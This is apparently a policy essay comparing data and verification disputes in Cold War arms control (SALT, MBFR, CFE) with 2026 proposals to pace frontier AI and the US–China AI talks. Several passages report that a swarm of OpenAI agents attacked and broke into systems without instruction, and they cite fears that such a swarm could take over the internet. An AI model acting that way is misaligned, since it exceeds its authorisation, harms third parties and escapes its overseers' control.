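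Article V of the agreement, reproduced in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, relied on "national technical means of verification". These are a state's own satellites and other sensors, which it can use without the other side's cooperation, so neither country had to admit inspectors. The article also prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately concealing things from them.

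This worked because the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles. A silo is a large hole in the ground that takes more than a year to build, but a spare missile can sit in a warehouse. American analysts were already counting launchers in 1961, even though they assumed that Soviet launchers had spare missiles for a second salvo.

Mobile launchers would have been much harder to count. The United States wanted to ban land-based mobile ICBMs because they were difficult to verify (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The interim agreement did not ban them, so the American delegation formally declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Since a missile on a truck could be identical to one in a silo, whether a rival could count it depended on how its owner deployed it.

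### Moscow's own figures in SALT II

In 1972 the United States worked from its own count of Soviet launchers. For SALT II, which President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, the two sides agreed on a data base as of 1 November 1978. Each also declared its own forces on the day of signature. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the documents.

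| | US, November 1978 | USSR, November 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of which with MIRVs | 550 | 576 | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 | 656 | 950 |
| of which with MIRVs | 496 | 128 | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 573 | 156 |
| **Total** | **2,284** | **2,504** | **2,283** | **2,504** |

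The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by the American Presidency Project, set an equal ceiling of 2,400 on the total and lowered it to 2,250 from 1981. On the declared figures, the Soviet Union would have to give up 254 launchers and bombers by then, and the United States 33. Each side had a reason to understate its forces, as it would under any equal ceiling.

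The Soviet figures were believable because Americans could check them against their own figures. One check requires only the two agreements. The 1972 limits allowed the Soviet Union 2,358 launchers in silos and submarines, and its 1979 declaration adds up to 2,348. The Soviets had also shifted from land to sea as the replacement rule required, with 220 fewer silos and 210 more submarine launchers than in 1972.

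Satellite images couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators adopted a counting rule. If a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, even if the missile inside had a single warhead. The rule could overstate a force, but each side could apply it by observing the other's missile tests, without knowing what was in each silo.

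The parties left one dispute out of the data base, over whether the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States and should therefore count as a heavy bomber. They agreed on a production rate without agreeing on the aircraft's range. Brezhnev separately assured Carter that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfires a year, and Carter said the United States was entering the agreement on that basis.

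The United States never ratified SALT II. The Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, six months after the treaty was signed, ended political support for it, although the agreed launcher count had not changed. The agreed baseline made it possible to write the treaty, but ratification also required governments that still wanted it.

### The soldiers in Central Europe

The Vienna talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in October 1973. They covered NATO forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and the forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe* describes how Moscow objected to the word "balanced" in the talks' title because it implied that the Pact had more troops and should make larger cuts.

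NATO wanted both alliances to come down to the same ceiling, at first about 700,000 ground troops each. The Warsaw Pact wanted both to make roughly equal cuts from their existing levels, which would keep the ratio between them.

In July 1973, three months before the talks began, the CIA raised the American estimate of Soviet ground troops in the area from 390,000 to about 460,000, and perhaps more. White House staff wrote to the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that their data was "turning to jelly", according to the State Department's document collection *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*.

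The new figure upset the American plan because a ceiling limits how many troops can remain, so any extra troops counted must be added to the cut. One option set a common ceiling for each alliance's stationed forces, meaning the foreign troops in the area but not the local armies. It required an American cut of 34,000 and a Soviet cut of 83,000. Counting 70,000 more Soviet troops raised the Soviet cut to 153,000, and the staff called the proposal ridiculous. The United States would now be asking for nearly twice as large a cut, although the forces in East Germany and Poland had not changed.

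The Pact declined to publish its own figures for more than two years. On 10 June 1976 it reported 987,300 troops in the area, of whom 805,000 were ground forces and 182,300 air force personnel. NATO's estimate of the same forces was 174,700 higher, or about 1,162,000. By the Pact's account, the two alliances were almost exactly equal.

The Western negotiators replied in December with figures of 731,000 ground troops and 921,000 troops in all. These figures left out the French forces in Germany because France refused to take part in the talks. A CIA briefing (1976) that August had put NATO's ground forces at 790,000, and the difference suggests there were about 60,000 French soldiers. Before the Western reply, the Soviet negotiator had refused to explain how the Pact reached its numbers until NATO produced its own. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, spent part of a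 September meeting discussing which side should go first.

### Why the figures differed by 174,700

One explanation is that the two sides counted different people. Earlier in the talks, the Pact's negotiators had seemed to accept that the count should cover all soldiers on active duty. But in the months before they presented their figures, they argued for excluding soldiers who did work that NATO gave to civilians, as well as those in schools, clubs and institutes. They also pointed out that their units were not at full strength, and that West Germany had a standby reserve which NATO left out of its total.

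The exclusions could account for the whole difference. The gap of 174,700 soldiers is 15% of NATO's estimate, so the two figures would match if about one Pact soldier in seven held a post of the kind the Pact wanted to exclude. This is conceivable, because the Pact's conscript armies used soldiers to build roads and run farms.

It is also plausible that the Pact deliberately understated its troop numbers. In May 1976 a National Security Council staff member wrote to Secretary of State Kissinger that the Soviets were manoeuvring to reduce or eliminate the disparity with NATO. Washington had expected them to present such figures in the previous round of talks, and they did so in June. Their total was only a few thousand above NATO's declared total, which is a suspicious coincidence if the Pact had simply applied a neutral definition. However, the staff member also noticed that the Pact's negotiators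 seemed confused about the exercise, and that the Soviets had returned to the subject of data at every opportunity since the previous summer. A government that wanted only to obstruct the talks could have kept refusing to give figures.

NATO's estimate might also have been wrong. The CIA had just revised its own figure for Soviet ground troops by 18%. In December 1973 it raised its estimates of air force personnel from 25,000 to 60,500 for Poland and from 12,000 to 38,300 for East Germany (CIA, 1973). It left out 120,000 to 175,000 border guards and internal security troops, some of whom had tanks, which is roughly the number of troops later in dispute.

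The allies disagreed among themselves too. Under an undated instruction in a CIA record, American delegates to a NATO conference on the data were to reserve their position if the others voted for totals materially higher than those agreed in June. The public Western figures for the Pact's ground forces rose over time. A November 1973 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, gave 925,000, and Britain's defence secretary told Parliament in October 1975 that the figure was about 930,000, as recorded in Hansard's *NATO and Warsaw Pact Force Levels*. The CIA's briefing of August 1976 gave 950,000.

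The CIA says in its history *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces* that high-resolution satellite images revealed deployed forces and the features of many weapons, but not the detail that the MBFR talks required. Analysts could count divisions and multiply by the number of soldiers they thought each one had. The 1976 briefing gives the Pact 58 divisions and 950,000 ground troops, or about 16,400 soldiers for each division and its supporting units. If analysts had assumed 10% too many soldiers per division, the total would have been about 86,000 too high.

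Better evidence came from agents inside the Pact's armies, above all Ryszard Kuklinski, a colonel on the Polish General Staff who had been in contact with the Americans since 1972. But American negotiators could hardly have shown his documents to a Soviet delegation without losing their best source, so the evidence that convinced the CIA was of little use for convincing the Soviets.

No later disclosure has shown exactly how much of the 174,700 each of the three explanations accounts for. The definitions probably explain a large part, because the Pact's negotiators named specific groups they wanted to exclude. The Pact's refusal to show how many soldiers were in each group is the main reason to suspect that it had also chosen the total in advance.

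### Attempts to get round the numbers

The negotiators tried several proposals that would have made the totals matter less. In December 1975 NATO offered to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads, 54 aircraft and 36 missile launchers if the Soviets withdrew a tank army of about 68,000 soldiers and 1,700 tanks. Both sides could identify a tank army and watch it leave. But NATO would make the trade only if the Soviets also accepted the common ceiling, so the total was still part of the negotiation.

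Brezhnev offered a simpler plan in January 1976. The United States and the Soviet Union would first withdraw forces equal to 2% or 3% of each alliance's strength in the area, and the other countries would freeze their forces and make cuts later. The next morning Kissinger asked Gromyko for the number the Soviets would use to calculate the percentage and said he couldn't reply without it, but Gromyko had no figure to give him.

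The table shows how much the disputed count affected the Pact's obligations under each proposal. The common ceiling is the 900,000 ground and air personnel that NATO suggested in December 1975.

| Proposal | Pact's cut on its own figures | Pact's cut on NATO's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alliance comes down to 900,000 | 87,300 | 262,000 | 174,700 |
| Each alliance cuts 3% | 29,619 | 34,860 | 5,241 |
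| One Soviet tank army leaves | 68,000 | 68,000 | 0 |

Under a common ceiling, the Pact has to cut the difference between its starting strength and the ceiling, so an error in the estimate of its starting strength changes the cut by the same amount. If each side instead cuts the same percentage of its troops, the cut changes by only that percentage of the error. Accepting NATO's estimate would have tripled the Pact's cut under a common ceiling but added about 5,000 soldiers to a 3% cut.

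With a small cut, the problem was instead that NATO could have watched soldiers leave but couldn't have told from its estimate of the total whether others had replaced them. The Soviets would have withdrawn 35,000 soldiers under Brezhnev's offer, and the Americans had revised their own estimate by twice that number in 1973. That year, when Moscow was suggesting cuts of 5%, Kissinger's adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt had already remarked that the margin of error might be larger than the reduction.

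In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting on agreed troop figures before the first cuts. It proposed that 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers leave, and that inspectors then check the forces that remained. The Soviet side rejected the inspections as excessive. The talks ended without a treaty in February 1989, after more than fifteen years.

### Did the data dispute cause the failure?

The State Department's official history of the talks calls the Pact's manpower "the central unresolved issue in the negotiations." The delegates argued about it, but there is reason to doubt that matching figures would have led to an agreement, since the talks had made very little progress in the two and a half years before the Pact produced any data.

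In February 1976, four months before the Pact's figures appeared, President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told him that the central issue was whether the two sides should make equal cuts or end up with equal forces. The Soviets had shown little flexibility on it. Kissinger had expected this from the beginning. In August 1973 he told Britain's defence minister that "no Soviet negotiator can sell this to the Politburo", referring to the withdrawal of 62,000 Soviet troops with their tanks in exchange for 29,000 American troops without tanks.

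Each side could defend its position on the principle by defending its numbers. If Moscow had accepted NATO's estimate, it would have conceded that the Pact had a large advantage, which would have made an equal ceiling harder to refuse. If NATO had accepted the Pact's figures, it would have given up its main argument for unequal cuts.

Neither side was very eager for large reductions in any case. Soviet troops in Eastern Europe faced NATO, but they also kept allied governments in power, as the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had shown. Withdrawing troops would have weakened Soviet control there, whatever the correct total was. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Force Reductions in Europe* (1973) included the troops' political role among the broad aims of Soviet policy.

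Historians usually trace American interest in the talks to pressure in Congress, where Senator Mike Mansfield wanted to bring many of the troops in Europe home. Negotiating gave the administration a reason to keep them there for the time being. Kissinger said in 1973 that too small a cut would not satisfy opinion at home and that one too large would cause trouble. Britain thought an American cut above 10% was too much. West Germany would not accept any limit specifically on its own army.

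The Pact's refusal of inspections explains the last years of the talks better than the first. The 1985 proposal comes closest to testing this, because NATO dropped its demand for agreed data and the deadlock continued. The test is imperfect, since NATO asked for inspections largely because it didn't trust the Pact's figures, so the dispute over figures was still part of the problem.

The evidence suggests that the data dispute was a real but secondary obstacle. It made any equal ceiling harder to accept and kept both governments from verifying even the small cuts they might have tolerated. But it did so much damage only because they disagreed about the principle. Two governments that wanted a 3% cut and were willing to let inspectors see the remaining soldiers could have accepted a difference of 5,000.

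### The treaty of 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) took about twenty months to negotiate. Talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, and 22 states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It covered the territory from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and limited each of the two groups of states to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

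Before the talks opened, three sets of public figures on the balance differed. The private International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) had published one, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. NATO published its own in November 1988. The Warsaw Pact followed on 30 January 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*.

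| Warsaw Pact forces | IISS | NATO | Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2.14 million | 3.1 million | 3.6 million |
| Tanks | 53,000 | 51,500 | 59,500 |

The highest figure is 68% above the lowest for soldiers and 16% above it for tanks. Different counting rules probably explain much of the spread in both rows, but they affected the count of soldiers far more. Equipment could also be hard to count. The Pact reported 71,600 artillery pieces where NATO had estimated 43,400. The CIA (1974) had corrected its count of the Pact's tanks in Central Europe by only 3%, from 15,500 to 16,000, but its briefing two years later gave 18,400. The Soviets may have added tanks in between, or the later figure may have included some that active units did not use.

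In 1976 the Pact had claimed fewer soldiers than NATO thought it had, but in January 1989 it claimed more tanks and artillery than NATO thought it had. A ceiling of 20,000 tanks would require the Pact to cut 39,500 by its own count, but only 31,500 by NATO's. A side's count is more believable when it increases that side's own cuts than when it reduces them, although nobody had yet agreed on the ceiling.

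The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* reports that American officials considered the Pact's numbers "in the right ballpark" and thought they might allow early agreement. They objected more to the Pact's figures for NATO. The newspaper's *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* quotes an official who called it misleading to include forces that might have missions outside Europe. The Pact credited NATO with 3.7 million soldiers, so it could still describe the overall balance as equal while admitting that it had many more tanks.

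The treaty handled these differences with common definitions and detailed lists. Each state reported its weapons by unit and location and updated the report every year. Inspectors from the other group could visit the listed sites at short notice, up to a quota. They could also ask to inspect other places, though the host could refuse. A delegation that doubted a country's total could now question the figure for a single regiment and visit its base to count the tanks. In 1976 the Pact had offered only totals, so NATO could not check the figures for individual units.

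The signatories left troop numbers to a separate agreement in 1992, which was only politically binding and let each state choose its own limit. Even with the Cold War over and inspections under way, they preferred not to make a treaty depend on a count of troops.

### What Gorbachev changed and what the methods added

The most important steps came before the treaty's methods existed. In 1986 Moscow accepted inspections on its own territory as part of an agreement on military exercises. In December 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut his forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The Pact then published its figures and accepted that the side with more tanks should give up more. Moscow had withheld these concessions throughout the MBFR talks, and no improvement in counting had forced it to make them.

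The fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 then removed one of the main reasons for keeping Soviet troops there, and the new governments in Hungary and Czechoslovakia asked the Soviet army to leave. By the time the parties signed in 1990, the Soviet Union already expected to withdraw the forces it was agreeing to limit.

The treaty's methods were most useful in a dispute after the signing. The Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. It also assigned three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment no longer counted. Because the lists named units and places, the other parties could identify the divisions and their weapons. They delayed ratification until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to count the equipment against its limits. A similar manoeuvre under an MBFR agreement on total manpower might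 have produced another argument about definitions that the parties had no way to settle.

The methods probably would not have succeeded without the change of policy, since Moscow had refused the inspections NATO proposed in 1985. Gorbachev could have made large cuts without a treaty, as his speech showed, but NATO would then have had only his word for what remained, and less reason to limit its own forces. His policy made an agreement possible, and the data exchange provided a way to hold his government to it when the Soviet military looked for exceptions.

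### What made missiles countable

An ICBM silo was large, stayed in one place, took a long time to build and looked like the silos at a test range. Each side had only one or two thousand, so a mistake of ten was less than 1% of the total. Just as important, nobody had to decide what a silo was for. The negotiators then chose the silo as their unit and set aside the missiles and warheads that satellites couldn't count.

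Soldiers were harder to count than missiles. They lived indoors, moved between units and could do civilian work one month and train for war the next. Peacetime divisions were often below full strength, and photographs didn't show by how much. Above all, the total depended on who counted as a soldier. Even access to every barracks would not have settled whether to include a soldier who taught in a military school. Tanks were easier to count than soldiers but harder than missiles. They could be moved and hidden under a roof, but whether something counted as a tank didn't depend on who drove it, and an inspector could count the ones in front of him.

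A large data centre is more like a barracks than a missile silo, because the building is visible from above but its contents are not. Negotiators could borrow the MIRV rule and count every building with a given power supply as full of the best chips available to its owner. This would overstate the computing power at some sites, and the side with older chips would object, but both governments could work out the total without inspecting the buildings. An unreleased model is harder to count than anything Cold War negotiators limited, because its owner can copy it in minutes and there may be nothing to photograph.

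## The slowdown proposals and US–China talks of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The length of the slowdown would depend on the American lead. He argued for it because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

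Amodei's plan has three steps: evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The American lead limits how much the democracies can slow down without China. If they slow down by more than their companies' lead, Amodei wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead." Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quoted this passage in a reply for ChinaTalk that December.

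### What the rule permits

Suppose American companies at full speed would reach the critical level in $M$ months. Chinese companies are $L$ months behind and equally fast, so they would reach it in $M + L$ months. If a slowdown delays the American companies by $D_{US}$ months and the Chinese companies by $D_{CN}$, the United States still gets there first, or at worst at the same time, when

$$D_{US} \le L + D_{CN}.$$

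The table applies this to four estimates of the lead. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, and CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts with Epoch AI's average of about seven months for Chinese models and adds two because American companies hold back their best models for longer, for a total of about nine.

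| American lead | Share of a one-year slowdown possible without China | Share of a two-year slowdown possible without China | Chinese delay needed for one year | Chinese delay needed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33% | 17% | 8 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 58% | 29% | 5 months | 17 months |
| 8 months | 67% | 33% | 4 months | 16 months |
| 9 months | 75% | 38% | 3 months | 15 months |

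The United States could not slow down by a full year on its own under any of these estimates. A shorter slowdown could still be worthwhile on Amodei's timetable. He feared that a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and a delay of 4 to 9 months would push that back to 10 to 21 months.

If China takes part, the length of the delay it has to accept depends on the estimate of the American lead. For a one-year American delay, China would have to delay eight months if the lead is four months, but only three if the lead is nine. For a two-year American delay, the same disagreement matters much less, since China would have to delay 15 to 20 months. If both sides accept equal delays, the condition holds for any American lead, so they don't need to estimate it.

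The rule also reverses some of the usual incentives to misstate the lead. Washington could demand a longer Chinese delay by claiming a small lead, and Beijing could offer a shorter delay by saying the US was far ahead.

Measuring the slowdown itself would be difficult too. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. To show that American companies had slowed down by seven months, someone would have to estimate how fast they would otherwise have gone.

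### A follower that depends on the leader

Amodei's rule assumes that Chinese companies would keep their present pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's article on an American slowdown disputes this, comparing Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. They train on American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy training data months later at a much lower price. The article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

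Most of that estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which calculated that the top American companies had about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, and that this should have produced a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The evidence on distillation is scarce, so the 6.5-month figure is less certain than it looks.

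Gan's equation shows how much this dependence could matter. Suppose the follower owes a fraction $s$ of its speed to the leader's work, and the leader slows to a fraction $v$ of its old pace. The gap then moves towards

$$L\left(1 - \frac{1-v}{s}\right),$$

measured in months of progress at the old pace. If the leader gives up a smaller share of its speed than the follower owes to copying, the follower never catches up.

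Suppose the critical level is 24 months away at full speed. If the United States slows down by a third, it will need 36 months, which gives Amodei his extra year. If China is seven months behind and keeps its pace, it would draw level after 21 months. But if half of China's speed depends on American work, the United States would still be ahead by about 2.7 months of progress when it reached the critical level. If only a quarter of China's speed does, China would draw level after about 39 months, shortly after the United States had reached the critical level.

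So the rule may be too strict, and a modest slowdown could last longer than the lead. But neither government knows $s$, and the Institute for Progress estimated the share of the lead that distillation recovers, which is a different quantity. $s$ may also be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards keep working, China should fall further behind as long as the Americans don't slow down, but an American slowdown would then slow China less.

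Mowshowitz similarly argues that a company that has relied on copying has nobody left to copy once it is in front. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that China would then push the frontier much further itself.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, would measure the lead differently, arguing that America's main advantage is its AI compute, about nine times China's, and that a lead of a few months in research matters less. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. If so, the United States could use up its lead on safety work and then rebuild it. At 1.9 times China's speed, it would regain a seven-month lead in about eight months.

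That recovery is probably too quick. If American companies already work almost twice as fast, their lead should have grown rapidly, but Epoch AI's average has stayed at around seven months. Copying could explain why the lead hasn't grown, and it would also make a lost lead harder to rebuild. Parrack's ratio of nine to one is also near the top of the range of 2.4 to 9.4 for the end of 2025.

### How large a lead is enough

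During Qian's trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with a slowdown. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She inferred from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better." Amodei had written that the democracies should keep their lead as large as possible.

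Her question adds a term to Amodei's rule. If the United States wants to finish with a lead of at least $B$ months, its slowdown has to satisfy

$$D_{US} \le L + D_{CN} - B.$$

With a lead of eight months and no Chinese participation, a government content with a two-month lead could slow down by six months, while one that insisted on eight could not slow down at all. Better tests can narrow the estimate of $L$, but $B$ is a political choice. If officials raise $B$ every time $L$ grows, they will never be able to slow down, however accurate the estimate of $L$ is.

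Qian thinks anxiety about China keeps $B$ high. Evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, but people in Washington also worry about China's researchers, electricity and data, and about how widely it uses AI. She argues that these worries are mostly mistaken or have little to do with frontier models:

- On researchers, Qian cites a study of 100 people of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions.
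- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the surplus into AI without advanced chips.
- Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and companies increasingly improve their models after the initial training on web text. By one estimate, this later work will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

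The argument about electricity is the most convincing, because memory and chips clearly limit what Huawei can supply. The study of researchers is weaker evidence, since it leaves out people who trained in China and never left. A data centre needs spare capacity on the local grid, so Qian's point that China uses less electricity per person is hardly relevant.

Qian calls the problem more psychological than technical, but the bargaining models offer another explanation for part of it. Someone who worries about Chinese electricity or engineers is usually forecasting where China will be in five years, and a government can reasonably refuse a deal today because it expects its rival to grow stronger. Qian replies that these advantages would not change the frontier within a slowdown of a year or two. That is a good answer for a short slowdown, but it is less reassuring to anyone who expects the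 limits to become permanent.

President Trump's position supports her view that better measurement would not be enough. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins," even though he said the United States was ahead. An evaluation showing a US lead would only have confirmed what he already believed.

But measurements do change some people's minds. In July, Axios declared the American lead gone based on Kimi K3's results. Parrack was at first unsure whether the United States could safely slow down, but decided that it could after comparing compute stocks. Qian's own article also uses figures to correct people's beliefs. Better estimates could help people who have already decided how much of a lead they need, though according to Qian, few people in Washington have decided that.

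### Why China might refuse

Beijing's public reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi himself, although such language more often comes from foreign ministry spokespeople. The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

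Chinese officials could draw this conclusion almost directly from the essay. In his New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Aditya Sinha points out that Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead through chip controls, tighter security and action against distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that Washington should pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls."

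Even equal terms could favour the United States. If both countries delay their progress by a year, China is still seven or eight months behind at the end. Equal limits on research would leave it further behind in everything else, as Parrack's figures show. The United States has nine units of compute for every Chinese one. If China uses half of its compute for research and the United States agrees to use no more than that amount, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI across its economy and armed forces, and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If the total ratio is five to one, which is closer to the middle of the published estimates, the ratio of remaining compute is still nine to one.

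Parrack presents this calculation as a reason Americans can safely slow down. A Chinese negotiator could use the same calculation as a reason to refuse a slowdown, and both would be right about the numbers.

The objection applies less if the United States slows down alone. Chinese companies could then close some of the gap, although they would also have fewer new American models to learn from. Beijing might therefore rather see Amodei persuade American companies to slow down than sign an agreement itself.

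### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments took up much less ambitious subjects than the pace of AI. Before their September dialogue on AI, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to begin discussing how to moderate that pace, but warned against expecting a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American delegation to the dialogue.

At their summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments issued similar statements, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, except that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI" while the White House wrote "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term.

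The statements left the practical details open. Stephen Wu, an investor interviewed by AFP, asked what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the line. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash would call for different officials. The channel could help most with an incident like OpenAI's, in which agents break into a system without being instructed to. If American AI agents did this to a Chinese power company, Washington would need a quick and credible way to tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack.

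Before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Reuters reported no result on testing methods.

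An interview with one side's minister is weaker evidence of the terms than the statements that both governments issued in September. Bessent also described the agreement in different ways. At one point he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would let a drone choose a target by itself as long as a person had approved the operation, which the first would not allow.

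Bessent also did not say how either side would check the other. A human who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell a quick approval like this from careful judgment.

The table sorts the results, and some proposals the governments did not adopt, by whether they require an estimate of each side's position.

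| Measure | Status by late November 2026 | Source of the terms | Baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Statements by both governments | None |
| Regular AI dialogue | Agreed in September | Statements by both governments | None |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | American aim for November | Bessent | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed in November | Bessent's interview | None |
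| Ban on AI-assisted bioweapons | Amodei's proposal | The New Indian Express | None |
| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | Amodei's proposal | The New Indian Express | Each side's rate of progress |
| American slowdown within the lead | Amodei's proposal | Qian's quotation | The lead in months |

Everything the two governments agreed on works the same way whichever country is ahead. This fits the view that a disputed lead blocks only agreements that depend on the lead. But it is only weak evidence, because none of the aims Bessent listed for November needed a baseline estimate of the lead either, and neither government had proposed a limit for the dispute to block.

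Amodei's essay sets out four levels of coordination with China, from the bioweapons ban to a full pause, and uses the SALT agreements as the model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure how fast AI is improving itself, since a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. SALT's negotiators faced a similar difficulty with warheads and limited launchers instead. The nearest substitute would be a limit on the computing power each company uses for research, but according to the column, Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs.

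### Confidence and willingness to talk

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI. This explanation for the talks seems to contradict Blainey and Fearon. In the bargaining model, a government is harder to satisfy when it is more confident than its rival thinks justified, which should make agreement less likely.

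The two claims concern different decisions. Trump gives up little by approving a hotline, and a president who says he is winning is harder to accuse of giving something away. But the same confidence means he would demand more in exchange for a limit. Chan himself considered a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

In a March 2025 commentary for LawAI, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib made the contrary case about limits. They imagined a race for a $50 million prize. A runner with half a mile left should keep running if the opponent has ten miles to go, but two runners still at the starting line would do better to agree to cancel the race. By this reasoning, a president who is sure of a large lead has little reason to accept a slowdown, while one who thinks the countries are level has much more.

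Trump's conduct that September fits both accounts. He rejected a slowdown on the grounds that the United States had to stay ahead, but agreed to the incident channel the same month. Because he was confident throughout, his conduct can't show what effect his confidence had. The timing suggests another explanation for the channel, since OpenAI's agents had just shown that AI could break into other organisations' computers without orders. Both governments would then have had reason to want a channel, even if Trump had thought China was ahead.

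Some American advisers would postpone a bargain until the lead is larger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the lead to gain time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. They also want governments to develop verification technology for rivals who distrust each other, which would help with any limit. Greater leverage should bring the United States better terms if China eventually agrees, but until then the prospect of it gives Washington a reason to wait and Beijing a reason to expect larger American demands once the lead has grown.

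### Other reasons for the modest results

Distrust is an obvious explanation. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, wrote in a letter to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*) that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". He cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but acknowledged that it did not cover the leaders who make the decisions.

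Trump and Xi still reached an agreement in November, during a scandal at Nvidia over alleged espionage and chip smuggling. Bessent said the espionage allegations did not come up between the two leaders. Distrust would be a greater obstacle to any limit that required inspections, but there is no public sign that they discussed one.

The dispute over chips didn't stop the modest agreements either. The Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent defended the restrictions afterwards and said China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. He also said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition." But Beijing could hardly accept a limit on its computing power while the United States was also deciding how many chips China could buy or rent.

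The best explanation for the absence of limits is that neither government wanted to slow down. Trump had rejected the idea, and Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In its public statements, China treated a slowdown as an American tactic. If the disputed lead had been the main obstacle, the two governments would probably have argued over the figures, as negotiators did for years in the talks on troops in Central Europe. There is no such argument in the public accounts of the September and November meetings.

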